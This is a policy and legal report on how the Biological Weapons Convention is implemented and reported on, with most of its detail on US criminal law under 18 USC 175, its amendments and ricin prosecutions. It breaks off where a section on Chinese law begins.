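# How the United States and China implement the Biological Weapons Convention and report on it, and whether those reports could cover AI

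## What the Convention requires: laws at home and annual reports

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological and toxin weapons and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. By December 2025 it had 189 states parties (countries bound by it), according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States and China are both parties; China joined in November 1984.

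Each member must write the Convention's ban into its own law. Each has also agreed to send the others an annual report on its highest-security laboratories, its biodefence research and a few related matters, though governments still argue about the terms of that agreement. The Convention has no inspectors, so a government that wants to check whether another is complying has to rely mainly on those reports, the other country's laws and scientific papers, and its own intelligence services.

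### What Article I bans

Under Article I, each state party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

The article applies a rule that specialists call the general purpose criterion, rather than listing forbidden germs. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the Convention prohibits everything relevant to it except what a state holds for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. For example, a public health institute may keep a little anthrax to test vaccines,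 but it may not keep vats of the same strain if it has no vaccine programme that would use them.

A rule of this kind does not go out of date. Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a toxin designed on a computer just as it does to ricin from castor beans. Guthrie makes the same point about undiscovered pathogens. But compliance depends on purpose, which cannot be observed directly, and fermenters, freezers and trained microbiologists look much alike in a vaccine programme and in a weapons programme. Guthrie also observes that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts widely regard it as the key to understanding what compliance means and how it might be checked.

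Article I lists development among the banned activities, but not research. Finding out why one strain of a virus spreads better than another is research, while turning that strain into something a military could use is development. The treaty does not define where research becomes development. Governments run lawful biodefence programmes close to this boundary, and a defender who wants to test a vaccine or a detector may well study the same properties that an attacker would. Much AI-related biological work, such as training a model to predict what a mutation does to a protein, also counts as research, at least until somebody uses the results to make a weapon.

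In the annual reports, governments have agreed to tell each other about research, even though Article I does not prohibit it. This is presumably because a peaceful programme is easiest to mistake for a weapons programme at the research stage.

### What Article IV adds

Article I is a promise by governments about their own conduct, and Article IV extends it to everyone else. Each state party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. This covers private companies, universities, individual scientists and would-be terrorists, as well as any laboratory that the state controls abroad.

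Prohibiting and preventing call for different kinds of law. To prohibit, a country needs criminal offences with penalties, and authorities who can investigate and prosecute them. To prevent, it needs rules that apply before a crime occurs, such as licences for handling dangerous pathogens, secure storage, checks on shipments and export controls. A country that has strong criminal laws but doesn't know which of its laboratories keep plague cultures has met only half of the obligation.

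Article IV lets each government decide how to implement the Convention, in line with its own "constitutional processes". The treaty includes no model statute, and no international body approves the measures a state adopts. Some countries have passed a dedicated biological weapons act, while others have included biological weapons in a wider law on chemical or nuclear weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes a handbook with no formal status, the *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA, 2023). It covers criminal law, controls on transfers, and biosafety and biosecurity (roughly, preventing accidental exposure to pathogens and preventing their theft or misuse). Its biosafety and biosecurity measures include lists of controlled agents, inventories, transport rules and measures on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that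 someone could readily use to cause harm.

### A treaty without a verification body

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no international organisation to implement it, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) explains in its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling...*. The closest equivalent is the unit itself, a secretariat in UNODA's Geneva branch. The treaty's members created it in 2006 and decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four.

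A state that suspects another of violating the Convention can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. The United States and China each hold a veto in the Council, so Article VI is of little use against either of them.

In the 1990s, members tried to make up for the Convention's lack of a verification system by negotiating a legally binding protocol that provided for declarations and visits to facilities. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and members have not agreed on a verification system since.

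In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie credits the Convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading in the way many commentators had feared, though he accepts the usual complaint that it is weak because it lacks institutions and formal verification. But a norm that most countries respect does not help a government that has doubts about one particular country. The members created the annual reports to address such doubts.

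### How the annual reports came about

The annual reports are called confidence-building measures, or CBMs. Members hold a conference to review the treaty about every five years, and at the Second Review Conference in 1986 they agreed on CBMs "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2022) describes what followed.

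At first, four measures covered high-containment laboratories (A), unusual outbreaks (B), the publication of research (C) and contacts between scientists (D). Experts from 39 countries met in the spring of 1987 to design the forms. They set a deadline of 15 April each year for information about the previous calendar year, which is still the rule.

The Third Review Conference made the only large expansion of the measures, in 1991. It added national biodefence programmes to measure A and created three new measures, on legislation (E), past weapons and defence programmes (F) and vaccine plants (G). It also introduced a cover sheet on which a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare".

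In 2006 the members could not agree on changes to the forms, but they did change how completed forms were collected and shared. Until then, UN staff had bound all the returns (a return is one country's completed set of forms for one year) into a single printed document, typically over 1,000 pages long and in an untranslated mixture of six languages. The staff had no explicit authority even to send a reminder. The 2006 conference moved the exchange to a secure website, told each government to name a contact person, and gave the new Implementation Support Unit the job of collecting returns and reminding governments to submit them.

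The substance of the forms dates from 1991. The Seventh Review Conference dropped Form D in 2011 and trimmed some of the others. Nobody has changed the forms since, although members in Geneva are now discussing a review of them.

### What goes on each form

Six lettered measures remain, and A has two parts. The table follows the forms as the 2011 conference adopted them.

| Form | What calls for an entry | What the government supplies |
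|---|---|---|
| A, part 1: research centres and laboratories | A maximum-containment laboratory (biosafety level 4, built for the most dangerous pathogens). A country without one gives the highest level it does have. | Name, address and responsible organisation; sources of money, including any from the defence ministry; number and size of the containment units; general description of the work and the types of microbe or toxin |
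| A, part 2: biodefence programmes | A national programme of biological defence research and development | Objectives, funding, main lines of research, use of contractors, organisation chart. For each major facility: floor space by containment level, staff numbers and disciplines, funding, publication policy, recent papers, agents studied |
| B: outbreaks | An outbreak of infectious disease, or a similar event caused by a toxin, that seems to depart from the normal pattern | Disease, place and date; suspected source and cause; numbers of cases and deaths; what was unusual; the response |
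| C: publication | No particular event; the measure concerns general policy | A free-text account of policy on publishing biological research, and of the relevant journals |
| E: legislation | Laws, regulations or other measures on the Article I ban, on exports and imports of pathogens and toxins, and on biosafety and biosecurity | Yes or no for each subject and each type of measure, and whether anything changed in the past year |
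| F: past programmes | Any offensive or defensive biological research and development programme since 1 January 1946 | Dates, and a summary of the work, including any production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling or destruction |
| G: vaccine plants | A plant, public or private, that makes vaccines licensed by the country for use in humans | Name, location and the diseases covered |

The forms differ in what triggers a declaration. Form A, part 1, depends on a laboratory's containment level, regardless of the purpose of its research. Form G depends on whether a factory makes a licensed product. Only the biodefence form starts from a programme and its aims, and the government must decide what counts as "biological defence". Form E requires less than its title suggests. A government can complete it with only yes answers, without explaining how any law works, though many attach lists of statutes.

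The BWC Implementation Support Unit lists proposals from 2017 to 2020 to address several of these limits, none of which won consensus. They would have made clear that part 2 of Form A covers civilian as well as military biodefence, asked for short descriptions of laws on Form E, and closed a loophole on Form G that lets a plant go unreported if its vaccines are licensed only by another country.

### Whether governments have to report

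The treaty text does not mention confidence-building measures (CBMs). The duty to submit them comes from Review Conference decisions, and members disagree about how much weight those decisions carry. The duty was originally described as "politically binding", a term for commitments that governments make to each other without the force of treaty law.

The best evidence on how officials understand the phrase is *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), an interview study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. They coded the interviews and notes using 73 thematic codes and concentrated on themes that came up in at least ten interviews or that divided the delegations from the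 independent experts.

Interviewees disagreed about whether submitting confidence-building measures (CBMs) is obligatory, and both views had substantial support, including among delegations. Some argued that a political commitment is still a commitment. The members adopted the CBMs by consensus in the final declarations of 1986 and 1991, and on this view those declarations have the same standing as other Review Conference decisions, such as those on collecting annual financial contributions, which nobody treats as optional. Others replied that the whole exercise is voluntary because it has no legal mandate.

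The wording can support reading the annual reports as either mandatory or voluntary. In 1986 the states parties agreed that they "are to implement" the measures, and the Implementation Support Unit holds that every member is to submit a return each year, even if only to report that it has nothing to declare. Later conferences have "urged" or "called upon" members to take part, which is not the usual language for a duty. Under either reading, there is no penalty for failing to report. Some interviewees thought making the reports legally binding might raise participation, but several insisted that this would have to be part of a full verification system, so it would have to wait until the dispute over verification, which has been running since 2001, is settled.

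### Who can read the returns, and who does

Each time it reports, a government chooses whether to make its return public or restrict it to other states parties, as UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* explains. Academics, journalists and campaign groups can read only the public returns. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 were public. Some interviewees suspected that certain governments had chosen "restricted" years ago and not reconsidered it since.

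The returns appear to get little scrutiny, even from those who have access to them. The members have never given the Implementation Support Unit a mandate to analyse what the returns contain, so it only counts them and publishes the count. In August 2025 the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates about a poll of national contact points, the officials who prepare the returns, taken at a workshop in late 2024 (United Nations, 2025, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*). Asked whether they looked at other countries' returns, 29% answered not at all, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. About 60 people took part, so the percentages are rough, and Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. But the CBMs are these officials' job, so if more than half of them seldom or never look at other countries' returns, their busier colleagues are unlikely to do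 so.

Language differences make the returns harder to use. Governments may report in any of the six official UN languages, and there is no budget for translation. One interviewee in the Johns Hopkins study recalled an estimate that translation would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. Between 2017 and 2021, two thirds of returns were in English and about 1% in Chinese. A new online platform, launched in March 2024, offers machine translation, but Shearer and colleagues report that it works only for public returns, because the software belongs to an outside company. Governments without Chinese or Arabic readers therefore still need their own human translators for restricted returns in those languages.

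Governments that do analyse returns tend to be selective. According to the interviewees, they look at returns from neighbours, from countries with capabilities like their own and from countries they suspect, or they turn to particular forms to learn about dual-use research or to see how a country describes its old weapons programme. There is no routine way to ask about something that looks odd. Article V consultations exist, but several interviewees thought them too formal and confrontational for a query about a form. Only a few delegations reported following up with another government directly.

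A return also cannot establish by itself whether a country is complying with the Convention. Feakes reminded the delegates that CBMs are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), reports broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to assess compliance, though many analysts see transparency and verification as points on one continuum. Working out what countries ought to know about each other is useful preparation for a verification system, even if the answers on today's forms fall well short of verification.

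### How many countries report

Participation was poor for most of the system's history but has improved quickly in recent years. In 2021, the number of returns reached half the membership for the first time, with 92 countries reporting. It passed 100 in 2023. The Johns Hopkins study's figure of 104 for that year excludes duplicates, such as a country's public and restricted versions of the same return; CBW Events gives 106. In 2024, a record 113 of the 187 member countries reported. By 12 September 2025, 108 had reported for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record by the end of the year.

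| Year received | Returns | Share open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | 78 to 92 a year | 35 to 40% |
| 2023 | 104 | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | |
| 2025 | 102 by mid-August, 108 by 12 September | 35% in mid-August |

Only 67 of the 2025 returns arrived by the April deadline, though that was up from 39 in 2020. In *How to submit*, UNODA tells members that a late return is much better than none. The number of members that have never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

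Training probably deserves much of the credit for the gains in reporting. The support unit ran 55 training activities between 2022 and August 2025, for 1,888 people from 145 member countries. The first return is the hard one. Shearer and colleagues found that 88 of the 128 countries that had sent their first return by 2020 reported in at least half of the years that followed. But voluntary donations pay for most of the training work, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

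More states now submit annual reports, but the share made public was no higher in 2025 than in 2017 to 2021. Outside researchers can therefore read more reports than before, but still only about a third of the total.

### What governments get out of reporting, and why some do not bother

The delegations that spoke to Shearer and colleagues described transparency as the purpose of the annual reports, but many of them stressed the benefits at home. To compile a report, a government has to contact its ministries, army, universities and vaccine makers, and in the process it finds out what biological work is going on in the country, who is in charge of it and where its laws have gaps. Poorer countries also used the reports to find partners for scientific cooperation and aid, and donors used them to see who might need help.

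Having to contact other agencies for information is also the main reason other countries don't submit returns. A small foreign ministry may have one or two people for all its disarmament reporting, and they also have to report to the Security Council on weapons proliferation and to the World Health Organization on epidemic preparedness. They may not know which laboratories count. Feakes added that in many countries the official responsible has no legal power to demand information from other agencies. Turnover is also high, and 42% of the contact points in the 2024 poll had been doing the job for only one or two years. Ministers are hard to persuade that a return is worth several weeks of somebody's time if few people read it. The interviewees said that low participation makes the returns less useful, which in turn discourages countries from participating.

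These explanations come mostly from countries that do report. Of the 23 delegation interviews in the Johns Hopkins study, 17 were with regular participants and only two with countries that had seldom or never sent a return. Eleven states parties declined to take part. The support unit also told members in both 2022 and 2025 that it had heard little from non-reporting countries about their reasons. A shortage of staff could plausibly explain why a small, poor country doesn't report, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a large country with a big biotechnology sector. The interviews don't rule out that some governments prefer not to disclose the information. The study is also an uneven basis for comparing the United States and China, because its list of participants names several US State Department officials and nobody from China, though three delegation interviewees asked to stay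 off the list.

Even if every country submitted a return, the returns could still be incomplete. Many interviewees worried about omissions, deliberate or not. Some omissions are unintentional, because countries differ over what "biodefence" covers and translations of key terms vary. But interviewees also thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or even anything that others could not already find elsewhere. There is no process for checking the returns, so readers cannot tell whether an omission is deliberate.

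Several interviewees pointed out that much high-consequence work takes place in laboratories at containment level 2 or 3, which part 1 of Form A does not require countries to name. Biotechnology has spread into universities and companies that the forms largely leave out. Experiments that once needed large-scale production of pathogens now need very little, so floor space and headcount, which the biodefence form collects in detail, have become poorer guides to what a laboratory can do. Some interviewees wanted the forms to ask for descriptions of research programmes instead, including those at lower containment levels. They also warned that each extra question could lead some countries that have only just started submitting the forms to stop submitting them.

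## How American law carries out the ban

### Fifteen years without a statute

When the United States ratified the Convention in 1975, it made a promise to other governments but did not create any crimes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1812 that federal courts can convict people only of offences that Congress has enacted. The president and the Senate make treaties without the House of Representatives, so ratifying a treaty cannot replace a criminal statute. The United States still had no federal law on biological weapons in 1976, so a private citizen who grew anthrax in a garage that year would not have broken one.

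Presidential policy and general criminal law partly filled the gap. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the stockpile destroyed, and that order bound the armed forces and federal agencies. For everyone else, prosecutors had to rely on murder law and a few federal offences, such as the old ban on mailing poisons and "all disease germs". In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Federal prosecutors charged the ringleaders under a law against tampering with consumer products. But these laws did not cover somebody who quietly stockpiled pathogens or helped a foreign government do so.

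Officials first considered a dedicated law in 1973, according to a letter Senator Herbert Kohl (1989) sent to supporters the day after the Senate passed his bill. The Senate vote was the first time either house had endorsed the idea. Kohl wrote that many observers, and several other countries, read Article IV as requiring domestic laws against biological weapons, and that the United States had "not yet taken this crucial step". Article IV asks for "any necessary measures", so a government could argue that its existing laws were enough. Congress did not take that view, and passed the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (U.S. Congress, 1990). The Act's first stated purpose is to implement the Convention, and its second is to protect the country against biological terrorism. President Bush (1990) signed it on 22 May 1990, saying it would "add teeth" to efforts to get rid of the weapons.

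The duty to legislate is in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. Two versions of a briefing for Congress, Jennings's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2001) and the Congressional Research Service's 2004 update under the same title, wrongly place it in Article VII. The error probably arose because the Chemical Weapons Convention's legislation clause is in Article VII.

### The main offence

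The Act added a chapter 10 to title 18 of the U.S. Code, the part that contains most federal crimes. Its central provision is section 175(a), in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. To convict somebody under it, the government has to prove that the person:

- developed, produced, stockpiled, transferred, acquired, retained or possessed something, or helped a foreign state or any organisation to do so;
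- did this with a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system;
- acted knowingly; and
- did it "for use as a weapon".

The maximum sentence is life in prison. A conviction does not require that anyone was hurt or that the defendant released anything. The list of prohibited acts follows Article I closely, adding transfer and possession, and like Article I it leaves out research. Congress also stated in the Act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research or development.

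The offence applies abroad if an American commits it or is its victim. Federal prosecutors can therefore charge an American who joins a foreign weapons programme or a foreigner who prepares an attack on Americans overseas. The offence does not clearly cover a foreign technician in an American-run laboratory abroad if no American is a victim, although Article IV of the Convention extends to places under a state's "control anywhere". Other statutes may cover some of these cases.

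The rest of the chapter deals with seizure, injunctions and definitions, and with some offences that Congress added later.

| Section | What it does | Maximum prison term | Exemption for government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Bans agents, toxins and delivery systems for use as a weapon | Life | None |
| 175(b) | Bans holding a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years | None |
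| 175a | Lets the Attorney General ask the military for help in an emergency | – | – |
| 175b | Bans listed agents for "restricted persons" and for anyone without a required registration | 10 years or 5 years | "Duly authorized" federal activity |
| 175c | Bans smallpox virus | Life (minimum 25 years) | Work under the Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| 176 | Allows seizure, forfeiture and destruction | – | – |
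| 177 | Allows civil injunctions | – | – |
| 178 | Defines the terms | – | – |

### What Congress changed, and why

The 1990 wording had two weaknesses. It did not mention attempts or threats, and it made possession a crime only if prosecutors could prove that the possession was for use as a weapon.

In 1995, owning plague bacteria was not in itself a crime. When Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white-supremacist ties, bought some by mail order that year, prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the supplier. The same year, police in Arkansas arrested Thomas Lavy under the 1989 Act over 130 grams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, that Canadian authorities had found two years earlier. Lavy killed himself in jail within days, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups. No jury decided whether so large a quantity could prove, without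 other evidence, that he meant it for use as a weapon.

In April 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress passed an antiterrorism law that made it a crime to attempt, threaten or conspire to commit the offence in section 175(a). Prosecutors can therefore charge someone for a threat even where there may be no usable weapon. In 2018, for instance, the Department of Justice announced the indictment of a Utah man named Allen for knowingly threatening to use ricin as a weapon and for six counts of mailing threats to the president and other officials. The 1996 law also widened the definitions to cover bioengineered components of microbes, and required the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens.

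The largest change came in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks and while letters containing anthrax were still in the news. It added the offence in section 175(b), which makes it a crime to knowingly hold biological material or a delivery system if a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity in the circumstances. Jennings, writing a few weeks later, called this a broader prohibition than section 175(a) because prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendant meant to use the material as a weapon. The 1990 Act had already used nearly the same wording, which is close to the Convention's general purpose criterion, to decide what the government could seize.

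The same law reversed the definition of "for use as a weapon". In the 1990 text, the phrase did not include possession for protective or other peaceful purposes. Since 2001 it has included possession for any other purpose. This goes further than a clarification, which is how Jennings described it. A prosecutor previously had to show that a non-peaceful purpose amounted to use as a weapon, but now, if the definition is taken literally, only has to show that the purpose was not peaceful.

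The drafters had also left out a comma after "protective", so the list of permitted purposes read "prophylactic, protective bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". One could read that as permitting research only if it was protective. A bioterrorism law of June 2002 added the missing comma, which made "bona fide research" a separate permitted purpose. It also revised the definitions to include synthesised components of microbes and synthesised molecules.

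### Seizure, injunctions and definitions

The government can remove a dangerous stock without first convicting anyone. *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction*, section 176 of the U.S. Code, lets the Attorney General ask a judge for a warrant to seize material connected with a section 175 crime, or material whose type or quantity has "no apparent justification" for a peaceful purpose. In an emergency, officers with probable cause can seize and destroy the material without a warrant. The owner then gets a hearing, where the government must show only that its case is more likely true than not. An owner accused only of holding an unjustified type or quantity can keep the material by proving that it is for a peaceful purpose and that the amount is reasonable for that purpose. Section 177 lets the United States ask a court to stop the same kinds of conduct, including preparations, and allows the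 same defence.

The definitions in section 178 are broad. A biological agent is any microorganism or infectious substance, or any natural, engineered or synthesised component of one, that can cause disease in a living organism, spoil food, water or equipment, or harm the environment. The section covers toxins "whatever their origin and method of production", which is similar to the wording of Article I. A delivery system is equipment specifically designed to spread an agent, or any vector, meaning an organism or molecule that can carry the agent to a host.

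All of these are physical things, so a genome sequence in a computer file or an AI model that can propose new toxins does not fit any of the definitions. Someone who used such a model as a step towards making a weapon could still be guilty of attempt or conspiracy, but someone who only produced a design, with no plan to make anything, would be hard to charge under this chapter.

### Restricted persons and smallpox

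Congress later added two offences that depend much less on purpose. In 2001, section 175b barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Restricted persons include people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and nationals, other than US permanent residents, of countries that the State Department has found to support terrorism. In 2002, Congress made it a crime for anyone to possess a select agent without the required registration. The prosecution must prove that the holder knowingly possessed the agent and lacked the registration, and the holder's reasons don't matter.

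For about fourteen years, a wrong cross-reference left ricin, one of the poisons that turns up most often in American cases, out of the offence of unregistered possession. In 2004 Congress changed section 175b to cite two sections of the health department's regulations for the list of substances it covers. Three months later the department moved part of the list, including ricin, to a different section, and nobody corrected the statute. In February 2017 a Georgia man, William Christopher Gibbs, went to hospital saying he had got ricin on himself while trying to make it, and police found a bottle in his car that tested positive. Prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession, but in September 2018 the judge dismissed the case because the statute as written did not cover ricin. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of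 2019* (2019) gives this history as the reason for a bill to correct the reference. The bill became law that July.

Section 175c, from 2004, bans producing, engineering, synthesising, acquiring or possessing variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The ban also covers any derivative of the most dangerous form of the virus that keeps more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. The section has no exception for research or other peaceful purposes, and exempts only work under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum sentence is 25 years, rising to 30 if the offender uses the virus or threatens to, and to life if somebody dies. Congress found that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to hold the virus without explicit government permission.

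### How prosecutors have proved intent

Prosecutors usually cannot show purpose directly, so in the reported cases they have relied on what defendants and their associates said and wrote. An early example is the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Baker* (1996). In 1992, Baker's wife took a coffee can to a Minnesota sheriff's office. It held a jar of powdered ricin, a solvent gel that might carry the poison through broken skin, rubber gloves and a note to "Doug". The note warned that after mixing "the slightest contact will kill you" and ended "Good hunting!!" Baker told the FBI he had meant to sprinkle the powder on his cabbages to kill insects. The jury convicted him and an associate, Leroy Wheeler, whose fingerprints were on the can and in a glove.

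The appeals court held that the jury could reasonably disbelieve the story about the cabbages, given the note, the extreme toxicity of ricin and Baker's admission that he knew it was dangerous. But it reversed Baker's conviction because the jury at the joint trial had heard evidence about a wider conspiracy that was admissible only against Wheeler, and the court saw a serious risk that this had prejudiced the jury against Baker. The court upheld Wheeler's conviction and 33-month sentence. Wheeler had listened to friends discuss killing people with ricin, and had given one of them the castor beans to process in Wheeler's shed.

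The jar contained about 0.7 grams of powder that was 5 percent ricin, or 35 milligrams of the toxin. A government witness said that was enough to kill 126 people. A toxicology laboratory could easily justify having the same amount, so the quantity was weak evidence without the note and the conversations.

Jeff Levenderis of Ohio supplied most of the evidence against himself. He had made ricin from an internet recipe in about 2000 and kept it in his freezer until 2011, when an acquaintance asked the fire department how to get rid of it. The FBI measured the amount at 35.9 grams. Levenderis first told the FBI that the substance was ant poison, but three days later he came in with a lawyer and admitted that it was a "high-grade, weaponized form of ricin". He had considered killing himself by burning down his house, with bottles of ricin in the doorways to keep firefighters out. He had also intended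 to poison his stepfather's soup.

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), Levenderis did not dispute that his purpose was non-peaceful, but argued that his conduct was too local to fall under a law implementing a treaty. A year earlier, in *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court had refused to apply the similar chemical weapons statute to a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The Sixth Circuit accepted the comparison and asked whether ricin and its intended use fitted the ordinary meaning of "biological weapon". It decided that they did, because ricin is far more dangerous than Bond's chemicals and the plan could have exposed many people. It upheld Levenderis's six-year sentence.

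In December 2014, Cheng Le used a hidden online market in New York to order ricin from a seller who was an FBI employee. In more than two dozen messages, Le asked how to poison a hospital patient without raising suspicion and proposed hiding a ricin pill in a bottle of ordinary ones. The FBI sent him a fake pill, so the case depended on the 1996 wording on attempts. Le was sentenced to 16 years in prison, and the Department of Justice described the verdict as the first trial conviction of its kind in that federal district.

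None of these defendants had a research post, a registration or a project that used ricin, so the cases are weak evidence of how a court would treat a professional with a plausible reason to hold the material.

### A worked example: a scientist with too much toxin

Suppose a university toxicologist's project uses about 20 milligrams of purified ricin a year, and a safety inspection finds 10 grams in her freezer, enough for 500 years. Her registration is in order, and nobody suspects her of planning to hurt anyone.

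Under section 175(a), the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she kept the ricin for use as a weapon. The size of the stock alone would be weak evidence of that, because she might have inherited it from a predecessor or made one large batch so that all her experiments would use identical material. A prosecutor could argue more literally that a surplus with no purpose has no peaceful purpose, and so falls within the 2001 definition of "for use as a weapon". But the Sixth Circuit looked to the ordinary meaning of a biological weapon, and most people would not call an old surplus in a freezer a weapon. She would probably be acquitted. An email offering to sell some of the ricin to a poisoner would change that, even if she had only a few milligrams.

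Section 175(b) puts her at much greater risk. The government would need to prove that she knowingly possessed the ricin and that the quantity was not reasonably justified in the circumstances. A 500-year supply is hard to justify, but she could point to a pending grant that needs several grams or show that other laboratories rely on her stock as a reference standard. If she could show neither, she might face up to ten years in prison, even though no one had claimed that she wanted a weapon.

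A prosecution for possessing too much of a toxin could depend on what the person knew about the surplus. The statute applies to someone who "knowingly possesses" an unjustified quantity, but it does not make clear whether that person must also know the facts that make the quantity unjustified. The Supreme Court usually presumes that a knowledge requirement covers the facts that make conduct criminal. Under that reading, someone who never checked what was in an inherited box would be at less risk of conviction than someone who weighed the ricin in it, logged it and kept it anyway.

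If prosecutors charged both offences, a conviction on one would probably rule out a separate conviction on the other. The trial judge in the Levenderis case treated section 175(b) as a lesser version of section 175(a) and threw out the second conviction. If officials believed the person had only been careless, they could use section 176 to seize the excess and take no further action.

### How the government checks its own work

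A biodefence laboratory may need to grow a dangerous strain or test how an attacker might spread it. In the United States, the departments that run biodefence programmes judge for themselves whether such work complies with the Convention.

A Defense Department directive requires all the department's activities to comply with arms control agreements. The offices in charge of a programme must make sure it complies, and they refer doubtful plans to a compliance review group of senior officials and lawyers, ideally before work starts. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs a national biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, has its own compliance review group, with a supporting office that examines projects. Reviewers can require changes to a project, such as smaller quantities or a different agent, or refuse to approve it.

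These reviews are the main safeguard against a federal programme drifting into work the convention bans, but the departments do not routinely publish the decisions or the reasoning behind them. The reviewers also belong to the organisation that wants the work done. Government lawyers have an obvious interest in not approving a treaty violation, but nobody outside the executive branch can regularly test the reviewers' conclusions.

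In September 2001, the *New York Times* disclosed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet in the late 1990s to learn how well it would spread an agent. Officials had disagreed about whether the Convention allowed this. The Convention makes an exception for protective work in its clause on agents and toxins, but not in its clause on means of delivery designed for hostile purposes. Some officials therefore thought that a working bomblet was banned whatever the reason for building it. Others replied that a model built to test defences was not designed for hostile purposes. The government held that the project complied with the treaty.

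The federal statute is more permissive than the treaty about building a bomblet for defensive purposes. Section 175(c) allows delivery systems, as well as agents and toxins, for "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". An American prosecutor could hardly object to such a bomblet, even if another country's diplomats could object under the treaty. A reviewer who checked only whether a project was legal under title 18 would not learn whether it complied with the treaty.

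### Whether a criminal law can restrain the state

Whether the 1989 Act applies to the federal government is unsettled. The best argument that it does is that section 175 applies to "whoever" commits the offence and has no exemption for official work. Congress wrote such exemptions elsewhere. The official edition of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts authorised federal activity in section 175b and work under the health secretary in section 175c. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the chemical weapons statute also exempts government agencies. It would be odd to read the same exemption into section 175, where Congress left it out, particularly since the law was meant to implement a treaty whose first article binds governments. There is also a precedent from 1937, when the Supreme Court held that a ban on wiretapping by "any person" covered federal agents.

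The argument that section 175 does not cover the government starts from the usual presumption that general words in a statute do not include the government. Congress may also have left out an exemption because it thought none was needed, since section 175 already permits lawful biodefence as "protective". Bush's signing statement also supports this reading, because he described the penalties as aimed at people who would use biological weapons or help them spread, and treated American compliance as a matter of the country having renounced the weapons.

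The practical objection is stronger than the textual one. The Attorney General decides whether to prosecute, and only the United States can ask for a seizure or an injunction under this chapter. If a president secretly ordered a weapons programme, the officials who could stop it under the Act would work for that president.

But states act through people, who can go to prison. Section 175 certainly applies to a government scientist who acts without authority. The FBI concluded that one such scientist, the Army researcher Bruce Ivins, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A later administration could also prosecute a scientist who followed orders. Section 175 offences count as federal crimes of terrorism, as Jennings noted, and such crimes have no time limit for prosecution if they create a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. A scientist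 asked to fill bomblets would therefore have good reason to want the order in writing and to consult a lawyer.

But if the lawyer approves the work, the Act deters staff much less. Courts are reluctant to convict people who reasonably relied on official assurances that their work was legal, and a president can issue pardons. The Act can therefore make it harder for a government to staff an openly illegal programme, but it adds little when a compliance review has wrongly approved the work. The United States has carried out Article IV with criminal penalties for private persons, but it relies mostly on internal reviews for its own programmes.

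### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The criminal provisions stayed the same. The official text of September 2025 records no amendment to section 175 since 2002 or to section 175b since 2019. PolicyRisk's *Prohibitions with Respect to Biological Weapons*, an unofficial copy updated on 22 September 2026, describes the same two offences in section 175.

The changes came in the supporting rules, which include the pathogen lists, export controls and oversight of risky research. An executive order of May 2025 paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible) and required officials to replace the existing oversight policy. A president can make such changes without Congress, and a successor can reverse them the same way.

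## How Chinese law carries out the ban, and how the two systems compare

### From accession to the first criminal provisions

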